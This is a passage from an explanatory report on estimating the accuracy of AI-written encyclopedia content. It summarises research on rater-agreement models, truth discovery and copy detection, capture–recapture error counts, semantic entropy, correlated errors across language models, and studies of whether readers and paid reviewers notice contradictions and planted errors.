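The output includes a probability for each item as well as an error rate for each rater. Suppose that, of the three checkers above, A labels a claim true while B and C label it false, and that half of all claims are true. A's label multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 90/10, or 9. B's and C's labels multiply the odds that it is false by 4 and 2.33, or 9.33 together. The claim is therefore only 51% likely to be false, despite the two-to-one vote.

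Later work found faster calculations and used further evidence. For yes-or-no labels, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extended the use of products for pairs of checkers to large groups. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, added contradictions. If a program labels something as both a city and a person, at least one of those labels must be wrong, regardless of the other programs' labels. By combining such rules with agreement, they estimated accuracy to within a few percent of the real figure on four sets of real data. An AI-written encyclopedia allows many checks of this kind. For example, a club can't win a regatta before it exists. However, the rowing club's article would pass such a test because it is consistent.

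Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that, among items in the same true category, raters make mistakes independently of one another, so the problem with A and B applies to it too.

### Scoring sources and claims together

Websites can replace checkers, but few of them cover the same facts. Truth discovery deals with this by alternately rating claims and sources. A claim gains credibility if accurate sources state it, and a source gains credibility if its claims seem true.

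*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied this to 2.8 billion statements that software had extracted from web pages. In the basic version, the program first assumes that every source has the same accuracy, such as 80%. It then calculates the probability of each competing value for a fact, such as a person's nationality. Next, it sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values on that source, and repeats the calculation with the new accuracies. The full version also estimates how often the software misread a page, because misreadings were far more common than errors on the pages themselves. Without that estimate, a site's accuracy score would fall because of statements that never appeared on it.

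The team scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. It then examined 100 random sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the sampled statements were trivial, off the site's topic or misread, and none failed for getting its facts wrong. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site, so the method found reliable sites that a popularity ranking would have placed low. Of 15 popular celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

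Inferring accuracy from agreement fails when sources copy each other, because the calculation treats each copy as independent evidence. The rowing club's founding year is 1887 on three pages and 1894 in the archive's catalogue. Suppose there are ten plausible wrong years. A source that is right 80% of the time then gives any particular wrong year only 2% of the time, so each page multiplies the odds of its year by 40. With three pages against one catalogue, the calculation favours 1887 by 1,600 to 1. In the next round it rates the three pages as more reliable and the archive as less reliable, so the error becomes harder to correct each time the calculation is repeated.

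### How shared mistakes reveal copying

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a way to detect copying between sources. Because a question usually has one right answer but many wrong ones, two sources that give the same wrong answer have probably copied. A shared right answer is little evidence of copying, since careful sources will often agree on it anyway.

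Their formulas give the strength of the clue. Suppose that each source is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its data. Two independent sources would give the same wrong answer to a question 0.04% of the time, while a copier and its source would do so 16% of the time. Each shared wrong answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying over independence by 400, while each shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

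Using this clue requires knowing which answers are wrong. The method handles this as truth discovery does, by making provisional guesses about the truth and about who copied whom, then using each to improve the other over repeated rounds.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava compared ways of resolving disagreements among sources, using the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers. A plain vote among the shops was right for 71% of these books. Weighting the shops by accuracy raised that to 79%, detecting copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. In a simulation in which four fifths of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without detecting copying did worse than a plain vote.

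This approach has an advantage for AI-written text because it compares the facts that sources state, so rewording a page doesn't hide the copying. Comparing wording failed on reworded pages in the tests by Metales and colleagues. But the approach needs many shared facts, and the bookshop study compared only shops that had at least ten books in common. The rowing club's pages may share only one date, and that date counts as a shared mistake only once the method rates it as doubtful.

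Someone who wants to plant one false claim can also defeat it by surrounding the claim with accurate information. *Integrating Conflicting Data* simulated groups of falsifiers working against 25 ordinary sources. When all the falsifiers repeated the same data, even 1,000 of them couldn't make one false value win. But when the lead falsifier was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of its data, four were enough. Changing five values at once took more than 700.

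Computing time is another obstacle to copy detection. *Knowledge-Based Trust* left copy detection out because nobody had made it work for billions of sources. Li, Dong and colleagues, who worked on speeding it up, report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that it can make truth discovery ten to a hundred times slower.

### How many errors did everyone miss?

The methods so far estimate how reliable a checker or source is. An editor may instead want to know how many errors are left in an article after two people have reviewed it. The mathematician George Pólya answered this in a one-page note, Polya (1976), *Probabilities in Proofreading*.

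Suppose that one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, and that 10 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests a detection rate of one half. If 15 errors are half of the total, there are about 30. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about 5 remain. In general, as Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, writes it, with a and b errors found and c in common:

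total ≈ ab/c

unfound ≈ (a − c)(b − c)/c

Biologists use this method, which they call capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in the next catch are marked. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) has since given the formula a more rigorous justification.

Pólya called it "an essential assumption" that the reviewers' chances of noticing an error are independent. If the reviewers share blind spots, their chances aren't independent and the estimate is too low. Suppose the article contains 20 more errors that neither reviewer could have noticed. Both lists stay the same and the formula still gives 30, although the real total is 50. This would happen if both reviewers only compared the article with its cited pages and those pages contained the same 20 errors.

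The estimate is also too low when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 20 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and two reviewers each notice 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Each will find about 22 errors, and about 17 will be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of about 29, so the reviewers would conclude that they had missed one or two errors when they had missed more than 30. This can happen even if the reviewers never communicate, because they find the same errors easy to spot.

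The formula can also overestimate the number of errors. If one reviewer concentrates on dates and another on names, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be far too high.

Software engineers have tested such estimates on code inspections. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that underestimation could be substantial. It recommended a model that lets some defects be harder to find than others, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) repeated that advice after tests on data from actual inspections. For an encyclopedia article with two reviewers, the simple formula's result is best read as a minimum. An estimate of five remaining errors means the article needs more work, but an estimate of zero may just mean that the reviewers tend to notice the same errors.

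### Asking one model many times

A second reviewer costs money, but asking a language model the same question again costs very little. The answers can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. If it has learned a fact, it should keep giving that fact, but its answer may change each time if it hasn't.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024 and explained in OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). OATML is their research group. The measure works like this:

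1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group. Another language model decides whether each answer implies the other, so "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go together.
3. Let p be the share of answers in each group, and calculate H = −Σ p log p over all the groups.

If ten answers all give 1887 as the club's founding year, there is one group and H is 0. If four give 1887, three give 1894 and three give 1901, H is 1.09 with natural logarithms. Ten different years would give the maximum, 2.30. A high H indicates more uncertainty, so any single answer is more likely to be wrong. Step 2 matters because counting different wordings as different answers would raise H even when they all stated the same fact.

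Semantic entropy exposes arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. It would probably have flagged the changing answers about England's last football trophy. It won't catch mistakes that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar said in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024).

Later researchers have measured that gap. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked the small model Llama 3 8B each question ten times and found that, for about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The paper proposes further training that rewards varied answers, so that an uncertain model is more likely to contradict itself. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine models at the point where each settled on an answer. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the right answer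 still had a probability of at least 0.2. An answer with a probability of 0.2 would appear at least once in ten repetitions about 90% of the time. For the other wrong answers, the right answer was less likely to appear.

Other work has tried to make the measure steadier or reduce the computation it needs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that give a similar signal with less computation. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that small changes to a model can shift the probabilities behind the score, and adjusts for this. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) addresses how high a score must be before it counts as a warning. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) examines how consistent a model's answers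 remain when uncertainty is expressed. For longer texts, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the measure to one claim at a time, checking whether each of 25 new answers supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

Retrieval adds a problem that none of these refinements solves. If the search returns the tourist site every time, the model will answer "1887" every time. The entropy will be zero because the answers all repeat the same source, whether or not that source agrees with the minute book.

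### Do different models make different mistakes?

Asking other models may not solve this, even if different companies trained them, because two models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, using only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

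Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But accurate models also shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones did, even across companies, so using better models doesn't make their errors independent.

Researchers express the loss as the number of independent checkers that would supply the same amount of information. For n checkers whose errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, that number is:

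n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to models that judged which of two answers was better. The errors of ten judges based on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4.

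The figure varies with the task:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in 568 forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three count as 1.2. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91 and two from different models had one of 0.59. Thirty answers from thirty different models would be worth 1.65 independent ones.
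- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 knew the answer to 98.4% of them, but the vote had no way of telling which one.

An average correlation can also understate how often every model is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote could have scored above 94.8%, since a vote can only choose an answer that some model gave. With only 17 such problems, the exact rate is uncertain. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure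 by all the models.

Shared errors distort grading too. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Hossain and colleagues found that, for some kinds of question, treating every judge's vote as separate evidence made one system look significantly better in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper test found no significant difference.

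These experiments don't establish why models fail together. Overlapping training data may be one cause, but Hossain and colleagues found that strong models shared errors even after accounting for how hard each question was for the weaker ones. Strong and weak models shared few errors with each other, so adding five weak judges to six strong ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But independent checkers help only if they are also accurate enough. The larger group's vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Bridging algorithms, discussed later, use a related idea when they give more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree.

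Nearly all of these tests had models answer questions without searching. Models that do search may read the same pages, which is another reason they could get the same questions wrong.

### Checking the claims that do have a reference

A few verified answers can correct errors in several of these methods. In the example with A, B and C, looking up five claims would almost certainly show whether A was right 90% of the time or 10%. Looking up 200 would put A's accuracy at about 90%, give or take 4 points, which rules out the false estimate of 98%. It would also show that A and B were both wrong on about 15 of those claims, compared with about 4 if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of verified answers like this to measure accuracy and find shared mistakes.

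Verified answers are hard to get. The easiest approach is to check the claims that already have a trusted record and apply the resulting error rate to the rest. *Knowledge-Based Trust* did something like this with Freebase, a public database of facts, but could use it to label only 26% of the statements its software had collected.

Claims that someone can look up are not a random sample, because they tend to concern famous people, large places and recent events, which many pages describe and which appear often in models' training data. If a system is wrong on 4% of the 26% of claims that can be looked up, and on 15% of the rest, its overall error rate is about 12%, three times what a spot check would show. The chatbots' poor results on voter guides for single addresses suggest that such a gap is realistic.

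A model's training data may also have included the test answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the models predicted some outcomes with near certainty, suggesting that their training data included those outcomes. The correlation barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis without 154 of the 568 questions, but an accuracy figure that included leaked answers would overstate how accurate the models are.

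Even a sound error rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement between AI and human marks depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. A developer who updates the model or changes its search engine needs a new sample. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues advise measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it marks.

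A random sample of the system's own claims doesn't favour well-documented ones. If checking a full sample properly is too much work, the checker can draw fewer claims and report results for well-documented and obscure ones separately, so that the rate for famous subjects isn't taken as the rate for obscure ones such as rowing clubs. Some obscure claims will have no record to check against. These belong in the report as unverified, because omitting them would bring back the bias towards well-documented claims.

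## When do readers notice contradictions in generated text?

AI systems hide many contradictions when they merge conflicting pages into one smooth sentence. Even a reader who knows nothing about the subject can use the contradictions that remain to find errors. Some of these are within a single answer, while others appear only when someone compares the answer with another page or asks the question again.

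Psychologists have been planting contradictions in texts since the 1970s to see whether readers notice them. Readers miss a surprising number, even when they are looking for them.

### Searching for contradictions and missing them

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. They told the students that the texts could contain contradictions and asked them to write down the numbers of the contradictory sentences. In two of each student's three texts, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. Students had the whole text in front of them and no time limit.

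Half the students read a single paragraph, and the other half read it after two introductory paragraphs. The wording of the contradiction also varied. In the politics text, one sentence said that voters' confusion might explain "the erratic changes" in their opinions. In one version, the next sentence said the confusion might explain "this stability", as if the reader already knew about the stability. The other version presented stable opinions as a new conclusion, saying that confusion keeps people out of politics and so steadies their views.

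Each combination of length and wording produced 47 readings, and the published counts give these shares of missed contradictions:

| Wording of the clashing information | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| As already known | 11% (5 of 47) | 36% (17 of 47) |
| As new | 32% (15 of 47) | 62% (29 of 47) |

Glenberg and his co-authors attribute the effect of wording to how readers connect sentences. Readers divide a sentence into information presented as known and information presented as new. They look for a match to the known part in the earlier text, and if the match fails, the contradiction becomes obvious. Readers don't expect new information to match anything, so they attach it to the rest without checking it. Introductory paragraphs make contradictions harder to notice because they offer more places to attach a statement, most of which don't conflict with it.

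The students rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 24 of the 29 misses in the hardest condition, the student rated their understanding of the text 3 or 4 out of 4. *The illusion of knowing* attributes this to readers assuming they understand until something goes wrong, such as an unfamiliar word or a failed match. A contradiction that causes no such failure doesn't lower their confidence.

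Students also falsely reported contradictions in texts that had none planted, at a rate of 17% for one-paragraph texts and 30% for three-paragraph texts. Greater reluctance to report contradictions therefore doesn't explain why readers missed them in longer texts.

These were easy contradictions, since both statements were explicit and next to each other. In two earlier experiments by the same team, a passage late in a 1,600-word text contradicted something readers had to infer from the earlier part. Nobody had asked them to look for contradictions. In the second experiment, every reader missed the contradiction, and 95% were confident that they had understood the passage.

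AI-written encyclopedia articles are often long, and most of their sentences present new information. If Glenberg's results apply to these articles, many of their contradictions are the kind that readers most often miss.

### What readers do with the clashing statement

Readers can miss a contradiction even when they have read the sentences that contain it. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, Baker and Anderson (1981) had 90 students read history passages on a computer that showed one sentence at a time and recorded how long each stayed on the screen. In one passage, a sentence said that all of a country's industries were privately owned, and the next said that the government owned the textile industry. Students spent longer on sentences that contradicted others and went back to them more often. So they reacted to the inconsistency, at least on average, although they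 differed widely in whether they later identified it.

Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, tested whether readers notice the contradictions that slow them down. They confirmed that people read contradictory sentences more slowly. But when asked to judge whether such sentences were consistent with the story, people overlooked almost half of the contradictions. In a third experiment, the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, and people answered those based on contradictory sentences about as accurately as those based on consistent ones. Readers evidently had the information they needed but hadn't used it while reading.

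Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, repeated the judging task in three online experiments with 689 people in total. In one story, two old men in a park watch people play a card game. After a passage about other things, one of the men wants to go back to the chess game. Participants judged every sentence and still missed 32% to 44% of such contradictions. Adding a picture of the card game made no significant difference.

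In the first of these experiments, Frick and Schüler afterwards asked which game the men had watched. For contradictory stories, 66% to 74% of answers named the version that came first, such as the card game. Most people had therefore remembered the earlier statement, so forgetting can't explain all the contradictions they missed.

Some readers forget part of a contradiction or explain it away without realising it. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, asked people to recall short paragraphs containing contradictory statements. Those who hadn't noticed the contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements or neither, or explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch think these readers relied too much on their prior beliefs or on the overall interpretation they had formed. For example, someone who has accepted 1887 as a rowing club's founding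 year might forget a later mention of 1894, or assume that was the year the club got its boathouse.

Passing over an apparent contradiction can be reasonable. In an earlier study by Baker, students identified only 38% of the confusing passages, even after she told them that such passages existed. Their comments showed that many had reread the text, made an inference that resolved the problem or decided that it was too trivial to matter. Writers leave gaps for readers to fill, and a reader who stopped at every apparent conflict would get through very little, but this habit becomes a problem when the text is wrong.

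### Do contradictions make people doubt a chatbot?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked each of 308 adults in the United States eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity.

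Each reply gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw one reply for each of the eight combinations. The researchers let participants open the links but told them not to search the web. They counted Theta's answer as accepted when the participant gave the same answer.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
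|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made participants more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, so it increased overreliance. Sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference in effect between right and wrong answers was statistically significant. When Theta gave both an explanation and sources, participants accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it gave neither.

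People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of 50 other people had answered correctly in a trial. Some participants who seemed to rely on Theta may just have held the same misconception.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta's explanation put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants got the question right 30.3% of the time when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it didn't.

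That is nearly double, but participants still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with about 73% of those with no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the extra trust that an explanation added.

The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random. ChatGPT had produced these three by itself when asked to argue for a wrong answer, so other features of those questions could explain part of the difference. The replies were also short enough for the researchers to look for contradictions by comparing every pair of statements, which soon becomes impractical in longer texts. A text with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 statements form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950.

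Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned contradictions to both right and wrong answers. Their 604 participants used chatbots at most twice a week. Many evidently noticed that something was wrong. They accepted 85% of Theta's answers when the explanation was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. They also spent about 20 seconds longer on the contradictory replies and wanted to ask a follow-up question about 43% of them, compared with 22% of the consistent ones.

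Participants answered about as accurately with contradictory explanations (44.9% of questions right) as with consistent ones (45.1%), because they also rejected right answers that came with a contradiction.

This result partly follows from the design, in which half of the contradictory replies had the right answer. If people accept a share q of all answers, right or wrong, and half of the answers are right, their accuracy is:

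q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2

Whatever the value of q, becoming more suspicious can't improve accuracy unless people reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Contradictions may be a better clue outside the experiment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found them in three of twelve explanations for wrong answers and in none of the twelve for right ones. If 80% of contradictory answers were wrong, lowering acceptance of them from 85% to 62% would raise accuracy on two-option questions from 29% to 43%.

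When a question has many possible answers, rejecting a wrong one doesn't identify the right one. A reader who sees an article give both 1887 and 1894 as the year a club was founded learns that the article is unreliable on this point, but still doesn't know when the club began.

### Contradictions between an answer and its source

An answer may be internally consistent and still contradict the page it cites. Readers have to open the page to notice this. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and only 45 opened one every time they had the chance.

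When Theta's answer was wrong, participants who had opened at least one source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had ignored the links. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the gap may be because more careful people opened sources. Even those who opened a source usually answered incorrectly. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas Seo and colleagues found that nearly a third of real chatbot citations distorted the cited page.

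People probably check less when nobody is watching. The same researchers also watched 16 people over video calls as they used ChatGPT and thought aloud. When these participants had sources, they opened them in about 64% of cases, compared with about 26% in the online experiment.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which people had more to compare. They worked on a split screen, with the task page on the left and a chatbot and a search engine on the right. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's replies and measured how much of it ended up in people's finished work.

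*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment, in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Participants who adopted little of the false information had read the task carefully and worked through the material in small steps. Those who adopted a lot tended to skip that first reading, copy whole paragraphs and keep going back to the chatbot. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway. The comparison can't show that careful reading prevented errors, since careful readers may differ in other ways.

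### Contradictions between encyclopedia pages

Contradictions between two pages are harder still, because a reader first has to find the other page. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a tool called CLAIRE to do the finding. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits a text into short claims, each of which makes sense on its own.
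2. CLAIRE searches Wikipedia for passages that bear on a claim, and uses what it finds to plan the next search.
3. If a name could refer to several people, or a passage depends on a technical term, CLAIRE looks for an explanation.
4. It scores the claim between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contradict another passage, and shows a person the evidence.

The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia as it stood in November 2024. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted another statement in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. The true share is probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

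This isn't Wikipedia's error rate, because one of two contradictory statements may be right, and a false statement contradicts nothing if the rest of Wikipedia doesn't cover the same fact. Still, ordinary reading had not removed these contradictions, even though people have been correcting Wikipedia for more than twenty years.

A contradiction between two articles can be hard to notice because each looks fine by itself. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa received a commission in 1936 at the age of 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34. In another case, the article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dated the first decipherable sentence to the 28th century BC, while a list of early writing dated an inscription from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th. Only a third article made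 clear that both were about the same inscription.

Semnani and colleagues then tested whether CLAIRE helps people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with the tool, which highlighted suspicious claims and linked to the evidence. They spent another 30 minutes on a different article without it, though they could use search engines and chatbots. With CLAIRE they found 64.7% more contradictions, and seven of the eight felt more confident. However, the group was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they already knew contained several contradictions. In an average article, the editors would have found fewer contradictions and might have spent more of their time on false alarms.

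Editors complained about false alarms. In the random sample, 21 of CLAIRE's 44 flags were wrong. The tool often confused people with the same name. One editor reported that it had flagged a whole list of buildings because it treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive. Another felt "very annoyed every time it was wrong". Editors who lose patience with a tool like this may start to ignore its correct warnings too.

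CLAIRE can't yet replace the editors. On a test set of 478 facts, it scored a contradictory fact higher than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That result comes from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is a poor guide to what current models could do.

However, changing the model doesn't guarantee a better score. In a separate comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini was as accurate as GPT-4o at giving yes-or-no verdicts, but it separated the two kinds of fact only 68% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4o. Nearly all of o3-mini's scores were close to 0 or 1, which made them less useful for deciding what to check first.

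The 17 people hired to label facts had graduate degrees and had passed a test. Even with the evidence already collected, they spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact. At that speed, checking an article with 100 facts would take almost 11 hours.

### Several answers to one question

Asking a chatbot the same question twice can also reveal a contradiction. Full Fact's daily test found answers that changed from one day to the next, and software can compare repeated answers automatically, using measures such as semantic entropy. Less is known about what ordinary readers do when they get conflicting answers.

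In the think-aloud study, one participant asked ChatGPT whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008, then to 2006. The participant noticed the contradiction, asked three more rounds of questions about the separate facts, and reached the right answer. Another participant stopped trusting ChatGPT after it answered simple questions inconsistently, and submitted a different answer from ChatGPT's.

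But asking again didn't help most people. After participants had answered their questions once, the researchers had them answer the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases, the participant's answer stayed the same. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some participants said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. This confidence may be unjustified, since models can repeat a mistake.

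Showing several answers side by side would save readers from having to ask again. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which inconsistencies between several responses also served as a warning. They suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions within an answer, but they didn't test this. The closest test, CLAIRE's with eight editors, used Wikipedia articles instead of chatbot answers.

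### What makes a contradiction easy to notice

These experiments suggest that readers are most likely to notice a contradiction when both statements are visible, close together and plainly about the same thing, and when readers know enough to recognise the conflict and have a reason to look. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than others.

Seeing both statements matters most when they are on different pages, because people seldom look for the other page. CLAIRE helped its editors mainly by finding that page for them. Within a single text, being able to see both statements is not enough. Glenberg's students could see the whole text and still missed up to 62% of the contradictions. None of the reading experiments varied only whether readers could see both statements, so they don't measure how much this helps.

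Glenberg's experiment did not test whether contradictions are harder to notice when the sentences are further apart, because the contradictory sentences were always next to each other. Readers missed more contradictions in longer texts because of the paragraphs that came before those sentences. *Discourse updating*, Richter and Singer's review of research on how readers revise their understanding, does list distance in the text among the factors that affect how easily readers recall an earlier statement. Another factor it lists is a change of scene. People remember an object less well after leaving the room it was in, even when they are no further away from it. A new section in an article might have a similar effect, but this is a guess.

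There is better evidence that readers must recognise that two statements are about the same thing to notice that they contradict each other. Changing only the wording, so that the clashing information seemed new, raised the share of misses from 11% to 32% in one paragraph and from 36% to 62% in three. Similarly, Frick and Schüler found that people missed more contradictions when the text said only "a game" and a picture showed the card game than when the text named it.

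There has been less research on how readers' knowledge affects whether they notice contradictions. Seeing the problem with Theta's figures for Brazil takes only division, but other cases need specialist knowledge. For example, one Wikipedia article gives the formula of the gemstone chrysoberyl as Al₂BeO₄ and another gives it as BeAl₂O₄. These look contradictory but represent the same compound. Prior beliefs can also keep readers from noticing contradictions, which is how Otero and Kintsch explain some of the ones their readers missed.

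A general warning does little to make readers look for errors. Baker and Anderson told half of their students in advance that some passages contained contradictions. The warning didn't make them read more slowly, look back more often or notice more contradictions. All the students expected questions about the text, so those without a warning may have been reading just as carefully. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI, but its false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before.

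Readers seem to notice more contradictions when their preparation is more specific. Frick and Schüler's participants detected 42% of the contradictions between a picture and the text when the instructions gave an example only of a contradiction within a text. In the next experiment, the instructions also included an example with a picture, and a different group detected 56%. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text. Those participants accepted 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% for all participants, and accepted consistent answers about as often as everyone else.

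The largest improvement came from Singer's direct questions, which almost eliminated the difference between contradictory and consistent sentences. A reader can do the same with an AI-written article by turning a fact into a question and looking for the answer everywhere it might appear. A reader who asks "In what year did the club begin?" can check the opening paragraph, the fact box, the history section and the cited page, and a conflicting year in any of them is then hard to miss. Checking every fact this way takes too long, so the reader has to choose the ones that matter.

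## How well do expert and paid reviewers catch errors?

Few readers have time to turn every fact in an article into a question and look up the answer, but reviewers do this kind of checking as a job. Some are doctors or lawyers who check AI output at work, and others are online workers paid a few pounds for a batch of ratings. Nearly all experiments on reviewers use tasks where the researchers know the right answers, because otherwise they couldn't count the errors reviewers missed.

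### Four ways to check a claim

A reviewer without an answer key who reads that a rowing club began in 1887 can do four things:

- Recall. A local historian may know the year. Most reviewers have never heard of the club, and anyone who has may have read about it on the tourist site.
- Open the sources. This catches a year that the system copied wrongly, but not one that the tourist site itself has wrong.
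- Test consistency. The reviewer can compare the year with other dates in the article, all of which may come from the same mistake.
- Judge plausibility. Plenty of rowing clubs date from the 1880s, so 1887 looks fine. A reviewer would notice 1387.

How well reviewers catch errors depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures against tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted errors. Workers caught 82% of the errors with confused digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. One figure was correct, but seeing why took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and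 only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

These workers could see the table on every screen, whereas a reviewer of an encyclopedia article would first have to find an equivalent.

### Fourteen errors in fifty hours

Imagine 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. A reviewer catches 70% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones:

caught = 0.70 × 20 = 14

missed = 0.30 × 20 = 6

false alarms = 0.05 × 980 = 49

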